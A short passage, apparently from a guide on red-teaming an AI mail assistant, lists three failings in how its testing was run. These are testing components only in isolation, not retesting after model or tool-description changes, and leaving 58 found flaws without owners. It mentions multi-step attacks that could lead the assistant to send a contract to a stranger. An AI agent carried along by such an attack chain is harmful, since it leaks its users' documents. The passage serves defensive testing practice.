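- They tested each component only on its own. The model may refuse a suspicious request and the mail program may check its inputs, yet the two together may send a contract to a stranger. Microsoft warns that tests of the model alone will not reveal attacks that run through several steps of a task.
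- Nobody retested after a change. The 300 failed attacks apply to one model with one set of instructions and tools. If the maker switches to a newer model, or a supplier rewrites a tool description, the old result no longer supports a rate below 1%.
- The findings have no owners. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the staff to fix them. If nobody assigns that work, the report changes nothing. Each of the assistant's 58 flaws needs a named person, a deadline and a test that shows the repair worked.
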